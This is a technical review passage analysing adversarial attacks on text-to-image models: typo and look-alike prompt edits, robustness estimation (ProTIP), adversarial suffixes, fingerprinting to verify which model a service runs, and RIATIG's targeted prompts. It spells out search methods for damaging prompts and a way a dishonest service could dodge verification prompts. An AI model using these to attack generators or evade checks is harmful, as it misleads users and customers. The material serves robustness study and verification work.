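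Using the same noise z for both prompts prevents this kind of accident, but it tests only one value of z, and a user normally gets new noise every time. The comparison that matters to the user is between all the images the model might generate for x and all those it might generate for x′. These are described by two probability distributions, Pr(Y | X = x) and Pr(Y | X = x′), where Y is the image that G generates from the prompt when z is random. A classifier is the special case in which all the probability falls on one label, so its distributions for two inputs are either identical or do not overlap.

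Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit the first formal definition of an attack on these distributions to Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*. The attacker's problem is:

maximise D(Pr(Y | X = x′) ‖ Pr(Y | X = x)), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ γ

Here D is a divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), d is the distance in meaning between the two prompts, and γ is the budget. This is the fixed-budget problem with D in place of the loss. D measures how much the two outputs differ, but not which is right, so only the limit on d can ensure that the change in output is an error.

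The Kullback–Leibler divergence can depend on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the clean prompt gives a ball 90% of the time and the altered prompt gives one 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.51 with the altered prompt first and 0.37 with the clean prompt first. Gao and colleagues put the altered prompt first, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues put it second when they restate the definition.

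### Typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes

Gao and colleagues wanted to test accidental mistakes, so they allowed three kinds of change. Typos delete, insert, swap or repeat characters, turning "a red ball" into "a rde ball". Look-alike characters turn "red" into "rêd" and "on" into "0n", with a zero. Sound-alike spellings turn "a red ball" into "a read ball". These rules serve as d in the definition, because nothing else in the search checks the meaning. But "read" is a real word that doesn't name a colour, so a model that draws a blue ball for "a read ball" hasn't clearly made a mistake.

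Nobody can write down the two distributions, so the program draws a sample of pictures from each, typically 15, and compares the samples. Gao and colleagues tried four ways to do this. One of the two best was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An image encoder turns every picture into a vector, and the program takes averages of the cosine similarities between pictures:

MMD² = (average similarity among the new pictures) + (average among the clean ones) − 2 × (average between new and clean)

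If these averages are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, the result is 0.80 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.25. If the altered prompt has no effect, the three averages are about equal and the result is near 0.

With cosine similarity as the kernel (the function that compares two pictures), MMD is the distance between the average vectors of the two samples, after each vector is scaled to length 1. Different distributions can have the same average. Suppose half the clean pictures have the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and half have (0.6, −0.8, 0), while half the new ones have (0.6, 0, 0.8) and half have (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both averages are (0.6, 0, 0), so MMD is 0 even though the samples share no vectors. Other kernels can detect such differences.

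The other successful measure reduces each picture to one number, its CLIP similarity to the clean prompt. The program then computes a t statistic, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard error of that difference.

A version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence did little better than random edits. Its score was higher when pictures resembled the altered prompt more than the clean one, so the search could raise the score by moving the altered prompt's CLIP embedding without making the pictures worse.

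The search is greedy. The program deletes each word in turn, generates a sample of pictures and records how far the distribution moves. It then takes the word with the largest effect, makes five random edits to it, and keeps the most damaging edit. If the divergence is still below a chosen threshold, it goes on to the next word. This is a black-box attack because it needs only the pictures.

Gao and colleagues also tested a version that scored only one image per prompt, to check that using multiple images helps. On 40 prompts with typos, the t-test version lowered the CLIP score clearly more than the single-image version did.

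### What people saw

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four sources. These are the results for the t-test version. The CLIP scores measure how well the pictures match the clean prompt and are multiplied by 100. "People" is the success rate according to human raters.

| Source of prompts | Clean: CLIP score | Typos: CLIP score | Typos: people | Look-alikes: CLIP score | Look-alikes: people | Sound-alikes: CLIP score | Sound-alikes: people |
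|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.6 | 23.2 | 84.3% | 23.1 | 84.7% | 22.7 | 86.2% |
| DiffusionDB | 29.2 | 22.7 | 76.6% | 22.7 | 76.6% | 22.9 | 75.5% |
| LAION-COCO | 27.5 | 21.7 | 80.2% | 21.3 | 81.9% | 21.8 | 79.3% |
| SBU Corpus | 25.0 | 19.7 | 84.3% | 19.0 | 85.4% | 18.9 | 85.4% |

Typo edits changed two or three characters on average, look-alike edits about two, and sound-alike edits five or six. Each attack tested 15 to 21 versions of a prompt, about half of them only to rank the words. If every version needed 15 images, an attack used between 220 and 320 images.

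Attacks with MMD made fewer edits and succeeded slightly less often. Gao and colleagues state that people confirmed at least 75% of attacks, but the rate was 70.1% for MMD attacks that used sound-alike spellings in DiffusionDB prompts.

Three people rated how well the pictures matched the clean prompt, and an attack counted as a success if the rating fell by more than one point. Gao and colleagues left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, which raises the success rate. If 72 of 100 edits made the picture worse and 10 made it better, the reported rate would be 72/90, or 80%. They also describe comparing an original image with an adversarial image. If the raters saw only one of each, some of the successes may be ordinary variation, as with the missing ball. Having raters compare two pictures from the same clean prompt would show how often this happens.

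Gao and colleagues also argue that their attack affects both the text encoder and the denoising process. They base this on how steeply the CLIP score of the images falls as the altered prompt becomes less similar to the clean one. However, they say the slope is greatest for attacks on the encoder alone, but then report slopes of 0.21 for those attacks and 0.46 for attacks on the denoising process alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list the method as an attack on the text encoder.

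### The share of edits that do no harm

A successful search shows that a damaging typo exists, but a person who mistypes a word doesn't choose the worst possible mistake. *ProTIP*, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, instead estimates how often a random edit leaves the pictures unchanged. For a classifier, this is the share of the ball around x in which the label stays the same:

R(x) = ∫ 1[f(x′) = f(x)] Pr(x′) dx′, over all x′ within distance γ of x

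The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and Pr(x′) is the probability of drawing x′. For the two-pixel classifier with a budget of 0.3, 0.5% of the ball was adversarial, so R(x) is 0.995. The version for a text-to-image model is:

R_M(x) = Σ 1[Pr(Y | X = x′) = Pr(Y | X = x)] Pr(x′), over all x′ with cos(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ

The formula uses a sum instead of an integral because prompts are discrete, and it tests whether two distributions are equal rather than two labels. T is CLIP's text encoder, and γ is the minimum similarity, so a higher γ allows fewer edits. Pr(x′) must be the probability of x′ among the allowed edits. Otherwise, if a fifth of random edits fell below γ, even a perfect model could score at most 0.8.

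To estimate R_M, a program makes random edits to a given share of the words. With an edit rate of 10%, it changes about one word in "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass", and with 20% it changes about two. It inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters, or simulates hitting a neighbouring key, and discards any result whose CLIP similarity to the clean prompt is below γ. In one of the paper's examples, "a red ball" becomes "a rad ball", which makes the colour unclear.

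The program then tests whether each remaining edit has changed the distribution. Like Gao and colleagues, it scores each picture by its CLIP similarity to the clean prompt. It then compares the scores for the clean and altered prompts with a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores don't differ, and the alternative is that the scores for the altered prompt are lower. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the edit counts as harmful.

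### Stopping early

Generating pictures takes far longer than running a classifier, so the program checks the scores up to five times and stops as soon as the answer is fairly clear. Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe the design in their appendix. The first check uses about 12 pictures from each prompt. The edit counts as harmful if the average score has fallen by at least 0.96 standard deviations, and as harmless if it has risen by at least 0.06. If the result is between these thresholds, the program adds about 12 pictures to each group and checks again. At the fifth check, with about 59 pictures in each group, the edit counts as harmful if the score has fallen by at least 0.385 standard deviations, and as harmless otherwise.

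The program tested 400 edits to one Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompt, each changing 10% of the words, and found 347 harmless. For 246 of these, it reached this result at the first check, using a fifth of the images that a full comparison would have needed. It also identified 68% of the harmful edits before the last check.

A second stopping rule determines how many edits to test. The tester sets a target, such as a robustness of at least 0.8, and a confidence parameter σ, where σ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. After each edit, the program subtracts a margin of error from the share of edits tested so far that were harmless. If the result reaches the target, the model passes for that prompt.

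The usual margin of error, from Hoeffding's inequality, holds only if the tester fixes the number of edits in advance. A tester who checks after every edit and stops as soon as the result is favourable is more likely to record a pass by chance. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, derived a larger margin that remains valid when the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, used it to test image classifiers against changes such as rotation and blur. Zhang, Tang and colleagues took their formula from *PRoA*.

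### Model versions and spell-checkers

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo on captions from MS-COCO. For one prompt they show in detail, version 1.5 met the robustness target of 0.8 with 10% of the words edited but missed it with 20%. Version 1.4 was less robust than version 1.5 at 10%. They approximated the true robustness by testing 1,000 edits with many more pictures for each, and the program's estimates moved towards that value as the number of edits grew.

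The prompt with 347 harmless edits is much more robust than average. Across 36 random prompts, the early looks alone found an average of 103 harmful edits per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 108 on version 1.4 and 112 on SDXL-Turbo. If the program also tested 400 edits for each of these prompts, average robustness was at most 0.74, 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The typical prompt would then fall below the 0.8 target, and the three models would differ little.

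They also used the program to compare three tools that correct a prompt before the model sees it: Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer. All three could improve robustness on an example prompt, and Autocorrect did best across the 36 prompts. The test favours spell-checkers, because restoring the original spelling turns x′ back into x. A tool that looks only for misspelled words would miss the error in "a read ball", because "read" is a correctly spelled word.

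### Checking the margin of error

For n edits, Zhang, Tang and colleagues print the margin as:

error = √( [0.6 × log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ) / 1.8] / n )

They report that 70 to 100 edits were enough to meet the target of 0.8 for one prompt. This doesn't follow from the formula if "log" means the natural logarithm. The table gives the highest possible lower bound on robustness for σ = 0.05, which occurs when every edit is harmless.

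| Edits tested, all harmless | Lower bound, natural logarithm | Lower bound, base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.714 | 0.812 |
| 100 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| 150 | 0.803 | 0.870 |

With natural logarithms, passing requires at least 146 edits, and more if even one is harmful. A looser confidence level can't explain the difference. The example settings in the code from Zhang, Tang and colleagues use σ = 0.3, which still requires 120 edits. Even σ = 1, which provides no confidence guarantee, requires 103.

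With base-10 logarithms, 62 harmless edits are enough, and the reported 70 to 100 leave room for a few harmful ones. The appendix suggests that the experiments used base 10, though it doesn't state which base they used. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues differentiate the formula, they include a factor of 1/ln 10, which is correct only for base 10. They also give a slope of 0.165 for one term at n = 2, whereas a natural logarithm would give 0.380.

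The base of the logarithm matters because the proof depends on natural logarithms. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend state a general theorem in which the margin is √([a × log(log_c n + 1) + b] / n) and the probability of exceeding it is at most ζ(2a/c) × e^(−2b/c). The zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which is finite only if s is greater than 1. They set a = 0.6 and c = 1.1, so s = 2a/c is about 1.09. Switching to base 10 has the same effect as dividing a by 2.3, which reduces s to 0.47. The sum is then infinite, so the theorem no longer limits the probability of exceeding the margin.

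A pass could still be correct, because these margins are much wider than necessary when nearly all the edits are harmless. If the true robustness were 0.8, the first 14 edits would all be harmless only 4.4% of the time. A tester could decide in advance to pass a model if its first 14 edits were harmless, and have 95% confidence in the result. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) derived tighter margins than Hoeffding's that also let the tester stop at any time.

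The prompt with 347 harmless edits out of 400 has an observed robustness of 0.868, but the lower bound is cautious enough that the prompt would still miss the target of 0.8 after 400 edits. At σ = 0.05, the bound is 0.746 with natural logarithms and 0.787 with base 10.

### Different distributions that pass the test

R_M counts an edit as harmless if the two distributions are equal. Almost every edit would fail this definition, since nearly any change to the prompt's embedding changes the probabilities a little. In practice, the program counts an edit as harmless when it finds no drop in the CLIP score, and it can miss a drop if there are too few pictures. Zhang, Tang and colleagues designed the test to detect a drop of half a standard deviation 70% of the time, so it misses 30% of such drops and a larger share of smaller ones. Generating more pictures would reveal more drops and make the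 same model appear less robust.

The test also classifies between 4% and 5% of edits that have no effect as harmful, so a perfect model would score about 0.95. Suppose that 60% of edits have no effect and the other 40% lower the score by half a standard deviation, a drop the test misses about 30% of the time. The program would then classify about 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 69% of the edits as harmless. The margin of error covers only the choice of edits, not the test's mistakes about each one, so testing more edits would narrow it without moving the estimate towards 60%.

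These mistakes limit how high a tester can set the target. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend required classifiers to be right on 95% of altered images. With natural logarithms and σ = 0.05, meeting that target would take more than 2,400 edits with no harmful ones, or about 29,000 pictures at 12 per edit. The test would wrongly reject about one edit in 20, so even a perfect model would almost certainly fail.

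Reducing each picture to one score hides other changes. If an edit makes every dog the same breed, or turns photographs into drawings, the pictures may match the clean prompt as well as before, although their distribution has changed. The test is also one-sided, so a rise in the score counts as harmless. This makes sense if the aim is to find errors, but it doesn't match a definition that requires equal distributions.

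Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose a single score because standard tests work poorly on data with as many dimensions as an image. They rejected MMD because it measures the distance between two distributions without deciding whether they differ. But a tester can use MMD to make that decision by shuffling the images between the two groups many times and checking how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. With a suitable kernel, this test would detect many changes that the CLIP score misses.

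### High similarity as a condition, low similarity as success

The condition cos(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ is meant to exclude edits that change the prompt's meaning, such as "ball" to "bell". Zhuang and colleagues' embedding attack minimises this cosine similarity. A suffix that lowers it therefore counts as progress towards a wrong picture in their attack, but as evidence in ProTIP that x′ no longer means the same as x.

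The two uses lead to opposite conclusions about a prompt such as "A snake and a young man C63RR", which a reader would still understand. If the suffix moves the embedding far enough, the attack has succeeded by its own measure, but ProTIP would discard the prompt before generating any images.

CLIP similarity can't serve both purposes on a model that reads its prompts through CLIP, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, because the threshold selects the edits that change the model's input least. Suppose a program makes ten random typos and a reader considers all ten prompts equivalent. Six pass the threshold, and one of these spoils the pictures. Four fail it, and three of these spoil the pictures. ProTIP would estimate a robustness of 5/6, or 0.83, while the reader would see good pictures for only six of the ten prompts. The threshold removes some edits that change the meaning, but it also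 removes some that change only how CLIP encodes it, and a robustness test should find the failures those edits cause.

A tester could measure closeness with a text encoder that the generator doesn't use, or ask people whether the altered prompt still means the same thing. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the kinds of edit instead of the CLIP similarity, but they asked people only about the pictures, so nobody checked whether the edited prompts kept their meaning. They used one version of CLIP for the search and another for the evaluation, but the two are closely related and may share weaknesses.

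In a version of their survey that includes papers from 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues still list ProTIP as the only study of probabilistic robustness in text-to-image models. *RT2I-Bench* compares attacks by how well they work, how well they transfer to other models and how easy they are to notice. *Cert-LAS* (2026) offers a provable guarantee for text-to-image models, but the guarantee covers the survival of a hidden watermark that identifies a model's owner. No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a similar guarantee against edits to the prompt.

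## The boundary between two concepts in a text-to-image model

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in its input space where the label changes. Each classifier has a slightly different boundary, so inputs close to it can identify the model. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) fingerprints a classifier by choosing data points near its boundary and recording the labels it gives them. Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent boundary in text-to-image models to check whether a paid image service runs the model it advertises.

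### From corgi to bagel

Zhao and colleagues mixed the embeddings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel":

e = (1 − λ) × T(corgi prompt) + λ × T(bagel prompt)

They raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and gave each mixture to the generator in place of a prompt's embedding. At each step they generated ten pictures and recorded the share that showed a corgi. The share fell from 1 to 0 over these ranges of λ:

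| Model | Transition range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.45–0.70 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.15 |
| Openjourney | 0.50–0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.15 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model has its own boundary, and that a prompt near one model's boundary will be unstable on that model but stable on others. The unstable ranges differ, but all five overlap between 0.60 and 0.65. Only Stable Diffusion 2.1 (below 0.45) and Openjourney (above 0.75) are unstable on a part of the line where every other model is stable.

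The ends of the ranges are also uncertain. If the true share of corgis at some λ were 90%, there would be a 35% chance that all ten pictures showed a corgi, and that λ would then appear to lie outside the range. The experiment covers only one pair of concepts.

### Why the boundary is a band

With the noise z fixed, the picture changes from a corgi to a bagel at a particular λ, much as a classifier's label flips. The value of λ where this happens depends on z. Suppose that for five draws of z, the picture changes at λ = 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. At λ = 0.52, three draws give a bagel and two give a corgi, so the share of corgis is 40%.

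Each picture a user generates starts from new noise, so for the user the boundary is a band in which the probability of a corgi falls gradually from 1 to 0. This applies the distributional view of a generator to a single yes-or-no question, whether the picture shows a corgi. One can still draw a surface where the probability is exactly one half, but crossing it makes no visible difference, because the probability is nearly the same on both sides.

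Language models have a similar band, which narrows as the softmax temperature falls. If only two next tokens are possible and one has a raw score 0.01 higher, the model picks that token 50.2% of the time at temperature 1 and 73.1% of the time at temperature 0.01. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the temperature approaches zero, an input with two tied tokens becomes an extremely sensitive detector of small changes to the model, while an input with a single leading token becomes useless for detecting them.

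Users of an image service usually have no such control. If the share of corgis fell at a constant rate across Stable Diffusion 2.1's range of 0.30, shifting the whole range by 0.01 would change the share by about three percentage points, and ten pictures are too few to detect a change that small.

### Prompts that should fail on only one model

*One Prompt to Verify Your Models* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the fraud these methods are meant to catch. A platform advertises DALL-E 3, which costs about $0.02 per picture, but runs a free model instead. With a million requests, it would gain $20,000 a day. The customer sees only the pictures, but the owner of the official model has its parameters and can supply a prompt that gives a telltale result only on that model.

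Guo and colleagues' method, TVN, looks for an adversarial prompt that does not transfer. Transfer helps a black-box attacker, but here it would make the wrong model pass the test. TVN adds a five-character suffix to the prompt x and uses a genetic search with three aims:

- lower the cosine similarity between T(x) and T(x′) in the target model's text encoder
- keep the similarity high in the text encoders of several substitute models
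- keep it high in a pre-trained CLIP encoder, which stands in for models outside the substitute set

In one example, the suffix made Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate a bulldozer instead of a cat. A suffix found with only the first aim also produced bulldozers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Hunyuan DiT.

These aims can't separate two models that share a text encoder, because the same similarity would have to be both low and high. Even with different encoders, the search may not find a suffix that works on only one model. The prompt made for Openjourney lowered the CLIP score of Openjourney's pictures from 29.7 to 22.6 and that of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures from 31.4 to 24.2, a drop of about 7 points for each. TVN accepts a model if its score is within three standard deviations of the target's average. For Openjourney, that range is 18.7 to 26.5, so a typical picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4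 would also pass.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless report an average accuracy of 91% across four models when the test uses one picture, and 97% when it uses five.

### Three stages

Boundary-aware prompt optimisation (BPO), the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from a clean prompt x and works only with the target model, so it needs no substitute models.

In the first stage, the program adds an eight-token suffix and changes it one token at a time to push T(x′) away from T(x), the objective that Zhuang and colleagues used. At each step it uses the gradient to list promising tokens, tries 256 replacements and keeps the best. It then generates a picture and uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture still shows what x describes. The search stops at the first prompt that fails this check. The program keeps this adversarial prompt and the prompt before it, which passed and differs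 by at most one token.

The second stage mixes the embeddings of these two prompts, as in the corgi experiment, and uses a binary search to find where the picture changes. No text that a customer could type has this mixed embedding, so the third stage searches for a new suffix whose embedding is as close to it as possible.

Here the goal is an x′ close to the band, at any distance from x, whereas in an ordinary attack x′ has to be close to x.

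### A binary search with random answers

A binary search repeatedly tests the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that must contain the boundary. BPO stops when the interval is shorter than 0.001, which takes ten tests.

Binary search works if every test result is correct. In BPO, each result comes from a single image, and in the band around the boundary the same embedding can pass or fail. If chance produces a wrong result, the search continues in the wrong half and can't return to the other.

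Suppose λ = 0 is the last prompt that passed, λ = 1 is the adversarial prompt, and the share of failing pictures rises evenly from 0 at λ = 0.2 to 1 at λ = 0.8. The first test, at λ = 0.5, is equally likely to pass or fail. If each test uses new noise, only about 39% of searches end at a point where the true share is between 40% and 60%. If every test uses the same noise, the search accurately finds the point where the picture changes for that noise, but that point falls in the same range only 20% of the time. In both cases, a second search with different noise could end far from the first. The figure of 0.001 measures how finely the program divides the line, not how accurately it locates the middle of the band.

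The first stage has the same weakness. If a harmless suffix gives a bad picture 5% of the time, a 20-step search will stop on a chance failure 64% of the time. The two starting prompts may then lie on the same side of the band.

Generating several pictures per test and going with the majority would make these errors rarer. Zhao and colleagues instead have the owner run BPO on ten base prompts, then keep the candidate whose ten pictures vary most in CLIP score. This checks that the prompt is unstable on the target, but the method doesn't check that it is stable on other models.

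### The consistency score

To test a service, the customer generates ten pictures from the chosen prompt. A vision-language model judges whether each one clearly and faithfully represents the original prompt, and r is the share that don't. The consistency score is:

C = |2r − 1|

If all ten pictures match the original prompt, or none do, C is 1. If three don't match, r is 0.3 and C is 0.4. If five don't match, C is 0. The service passes if its score is no higher than Cₜ, the score the owner measured on the genuine model.

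Even a perfect boundary prompt, with a true share of exactly one half, seldom gives exactly five of ten:

| Pictures that depart | C | Probability | Probability of this C or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 4 or 6 | 0.2 | 41.0% | 65.6% |
| 3 or 7 | 0.4 | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.6 | 8.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 or 9 | 0.8 | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| 0 or 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 100% |

The last column is also the chance that the genuine model passes when Cₜ has the value in that row. An honest service would fail the test three times out of four if the owner happened to measure Cₜ = 0, even though that value makes the prompt look ideal. If the owner and the customer each generate ten new pictures, the genuine model passes about 65% of the time on average. A less even split hardly changes this figure, which stays between about 60% and 66% for any true share between 10% and 90%.

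A fixed range would work better. If the rule accepted any result from two to eight, the genuine model would pass 97.9% of the time with an evenly split prompt, while another model whose pictures depart 2% of the time would pass only 1.6%.

### Accuracy on five models

Zhao and colleagues made one final prompt for each of the five models and tested each prompt on all five, for a total of 25 decisions. The accuracies reported for TVN are multiples of one sixth, so there seem to have been six TVN decisions per prompt. The table gives the published accuracies as numbers of correct decisions.

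| Target model | Last prompt that passed | Adversarial prompt | Final BPO prompt | TVN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Openjourney | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
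| Total | 17 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 18 of 30 |

BPO's accuracy was 96% and TVN's was 60%, far below the figures that Guo and colleagues reported with different prompts and models. BPO took 159 seconds per prompt, about half of TVN's 321. BPO's only error was to accept a wrong model as Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The first stage alone produces 21 correct decisions. Adding the binary search and the fitted prompt increases that total by only three, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 it reduces the number correct by one. Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.80 for the last prompt that passed, but the rows they report average 0.68.

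Twenty of the 25 decisions concern a model that should fail. One of those 20 was wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%. The other five concern the genuine model, which passed every time. With new pictures and an average pass rate of 65%, it would pass all five only about 11% of the time. It would pass automatically if the score that set Cₜ was also used as its test result. The test therefore gives little information about how often an honest service would fail.

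### Other ways to recognise a model

A dishonest service may recognize a test prompt by its nonsense suffix. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues tried a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It flagged all ten of their verification prompts and one of ten ordinary prompts. A service could send the flagged prompts to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. BPO's suffixes probably have the same problem, because the search doesn't reward natural wording.

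In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the opposite signal. They look for readable prompts whose pictures are unusually alike across different noise on one model, often because the model has memorised a training image. Their test compares 16 pictures, four from each of four prompts, with the source model's normal variation. In their comparison, TVN misidentified Stable Diffusion 2.1 as version 1.4, while their own test distinguished the two.

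The fingerprint, however, is meant to prove that a model derives from a stolen one, so a match between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and version 1.4 counts as a success. A customer who had paid for version 1.4 would want a service running version 1.5 to fail the test.

In *CSF*, Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026) also trace a model's origin, but they compare whole distributions instead of looking for one unstable point. They use vague prompts such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal" and record how often a model draws each kind of animal. With 30 pictures for each of 42 prompts, they matched all 13 modified models to the correct family out of six. They estimate that generating these 1,260 pictures would cost about $50 per model on a commercial service.

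## Attacks defined by the image wanted

Most attacks on prompts succeed if the model produces any wrong image. In *RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has a particular target image and must find a prompt that produces something very like it but doesn't appear to describe it.

Let v be the wanted picture and p the plain prompt for it. If v shows a clock in a blue sky, p might be "a clock is flying in the blue sky". The problem is:

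maximise S(G(x′), v), subject to d(x′, p) > η

Here S is the CLIP similarity of two pictures, d is 1 minus the CLIP similarity of two texts, and η is the minimum distance allowed between the attacker's prompt and p. With η = 0.5, the attacker can't use a prompt whose similarity to p is 0.7, because its distance from p is only 0.3.

### The reversed limit

| | Targeted attack on a classifier | RIATIG |
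|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | A label t | A picture v |
| Output test | f(x′) = t | G(x′) is similar to v |
| Input used to measure distance | A clean image x that does not show t | A plain prompt p that asks for v |
| Allowed distance | At most ε | More than η |

Each limit rules out a solution in which the model makes no mistake. The upper limit stops an attacker from replacing the cat photograph with one of a dog, and the lower limit stops an attacker who wants a clock in the sky from typing p.

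The lower limit does this less well. Nearly every image in a small ball around a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the label "dog" is wrong there. But almost any text is far from p, and some of those texts are other ways of asking for v. One prompt from Liu, Wu and colleagues is "Zeedonk is on the side of a hill". A zeedonk is a cross between a zebra and a donkey, so a striped animal on a hill is a sensible output for that prompt, even if the attacker's plain prompt never mentioned a zeedonk.

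The search starts from a clean input x, an unrelated caption such as one about a red double-decker bus, and favours edits that keep the text looking ordinary. But x doesn't appear in the formula, and nothing caps the total change from x.

### What the success rates measure

Liu, Wu and colleagues scored each generated picture with ViLT, a model that matches images with texts. ViLT ranked 100 captions by how well they fitted the picture. One described the wanted picture and the other 99 were random mismatches. Under the stricter of two tests, the attack succeeded if the right caption ranked first, which would happen 1% of the time by chance.

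The attack succeeded on eight to ten of the ten prompts tried on each of six models. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed on all ten about 5% of the time. A further 50 attempts on each of two models give a better estimate. The attack succeeded 45 times on DALL·E mini, a small open imitation of OpenAI's first DALL·E, and 42 times on DF-GAN, an older generator.

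The results are weaker evidence about Imagen and DALL·E 2 than readers might assume from the names. Google had not released Imagen, so Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked a version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For DALL·E 2, they ran the search on an open copy and then tested the finished prompts on OpenAI's service.

The test is also less strict than the objective. Liu, Wu and colleagues reject category labels for measuring success because "school bus" omits the colour of the bus and everything around it. But 99 random captions will seldom include another bus, so the right caption would probably rank first for a picture of almost any bus. When they repeated the experiment with ten different target pictures that shared one meaning, they averaged 9.7 successes out of 10 on DALL·E mini. The attack seems to produce what the caption describes, but there is little evidence that it reproduces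 the particular picture.

It is also uncertain how well the prompts hide their purpose. The results include a column called "semantic distance", which is actually the cosine similarity between the altered prompt and the plain prompt p, computed with a separate sentence encoder, so lower values are better. On the three newer models it was between 0.23 and 0.27, so the altered prompts were far from p by that measure. They were less convincing as ordinary English, since the writing tool Grammarly flagged 80% of them.

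### Made-up words

People had already found prompts that produce a recognisable object without naming it in any language. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, prompted DALL·E 2 with gibberish text that it had drawn in its own pictures. Some of this text consistently produced pictures of the same kind of thing, which suggested that the model had its own vocabulary.

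Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation with Made-Up Words*, designed made-up words to produce particular images. For example, "falaiscoglieklippantilado" joins pieces of the French, Italian, German and Spanish words for a cliff (*falaise*, *scogliera*, *Klippe* and *acantilado*) and produces images of cliffs. This probably works because the text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments, some of which also occur in captions of cliffs. Other made-up words only resemble a familiar type of name. "Rygamera pultris", for example, looks like the Latin name of a species and produces images of fish.

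Gu traces a later character-level search for adversarial prompts to these two discoveries. How dependable the words are is another matter. According to Liu, Wu and colleagues, most of the gibberish in the hidden vocabulary does not reliably produce one category of picture. They compared the approaches with their own, on ten attempts each:

| Source of the prompt | DALL·E mini | DALL·E 2 | Imagen |
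|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vocabulary | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pieces of words from several languages | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Words that resemble a type of name | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| RIATIG | 9 | 10 | 10 |

These counts come from the researchers who developed the method in the last row, and a difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to be meaningful. But the hidden vocabulary did worst on all three models, which fits the objection that its effect is inconsistent. RIATIG's prompts were more consistent. When Liu, Wu and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times on each of the three models, ViLT always ranked the right caption among its top three.

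It is harder to say whether any of these results is an error. In "A snake and a young man C63RR", the words before "C63RR" still make clear what the picture should contain. A prompt of only "rygamera pultris" has no correct picture, so a picture of a fish can't be wrong. A reader who knows the languages combined in "falaiscoglieklippantilado" might even guess that it means a cliff. Liu, Wu and colleagues make a similar complaint about "creepooky", a blend of "creepy" and "spooky" that produces a creepy and spooky person, as the word suggests.

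### The meanings of "targeted"

Liu, Wu and colleagues call their attack targeted because the attacker chooses the resulting image in advance, much as an attacker on a classifier chooses the label t. Zhuang and colleagues also call one version of their attack targeted, but in that version the attacker chooses an object to remove from the image and does not specify what replaces it.

In the 2024 survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a targeted attack is one that gets forbidden images past a model's safeguards. The target therefore depends partly on the operator of the service, who decides what is forbidden. RIATIG's attack to produce a clock in the sky is not targeted in this sense, because clocks aren't forbidden. It doesn't fit well in the survey's untargeted category either, because the attacker wants one particular picture.

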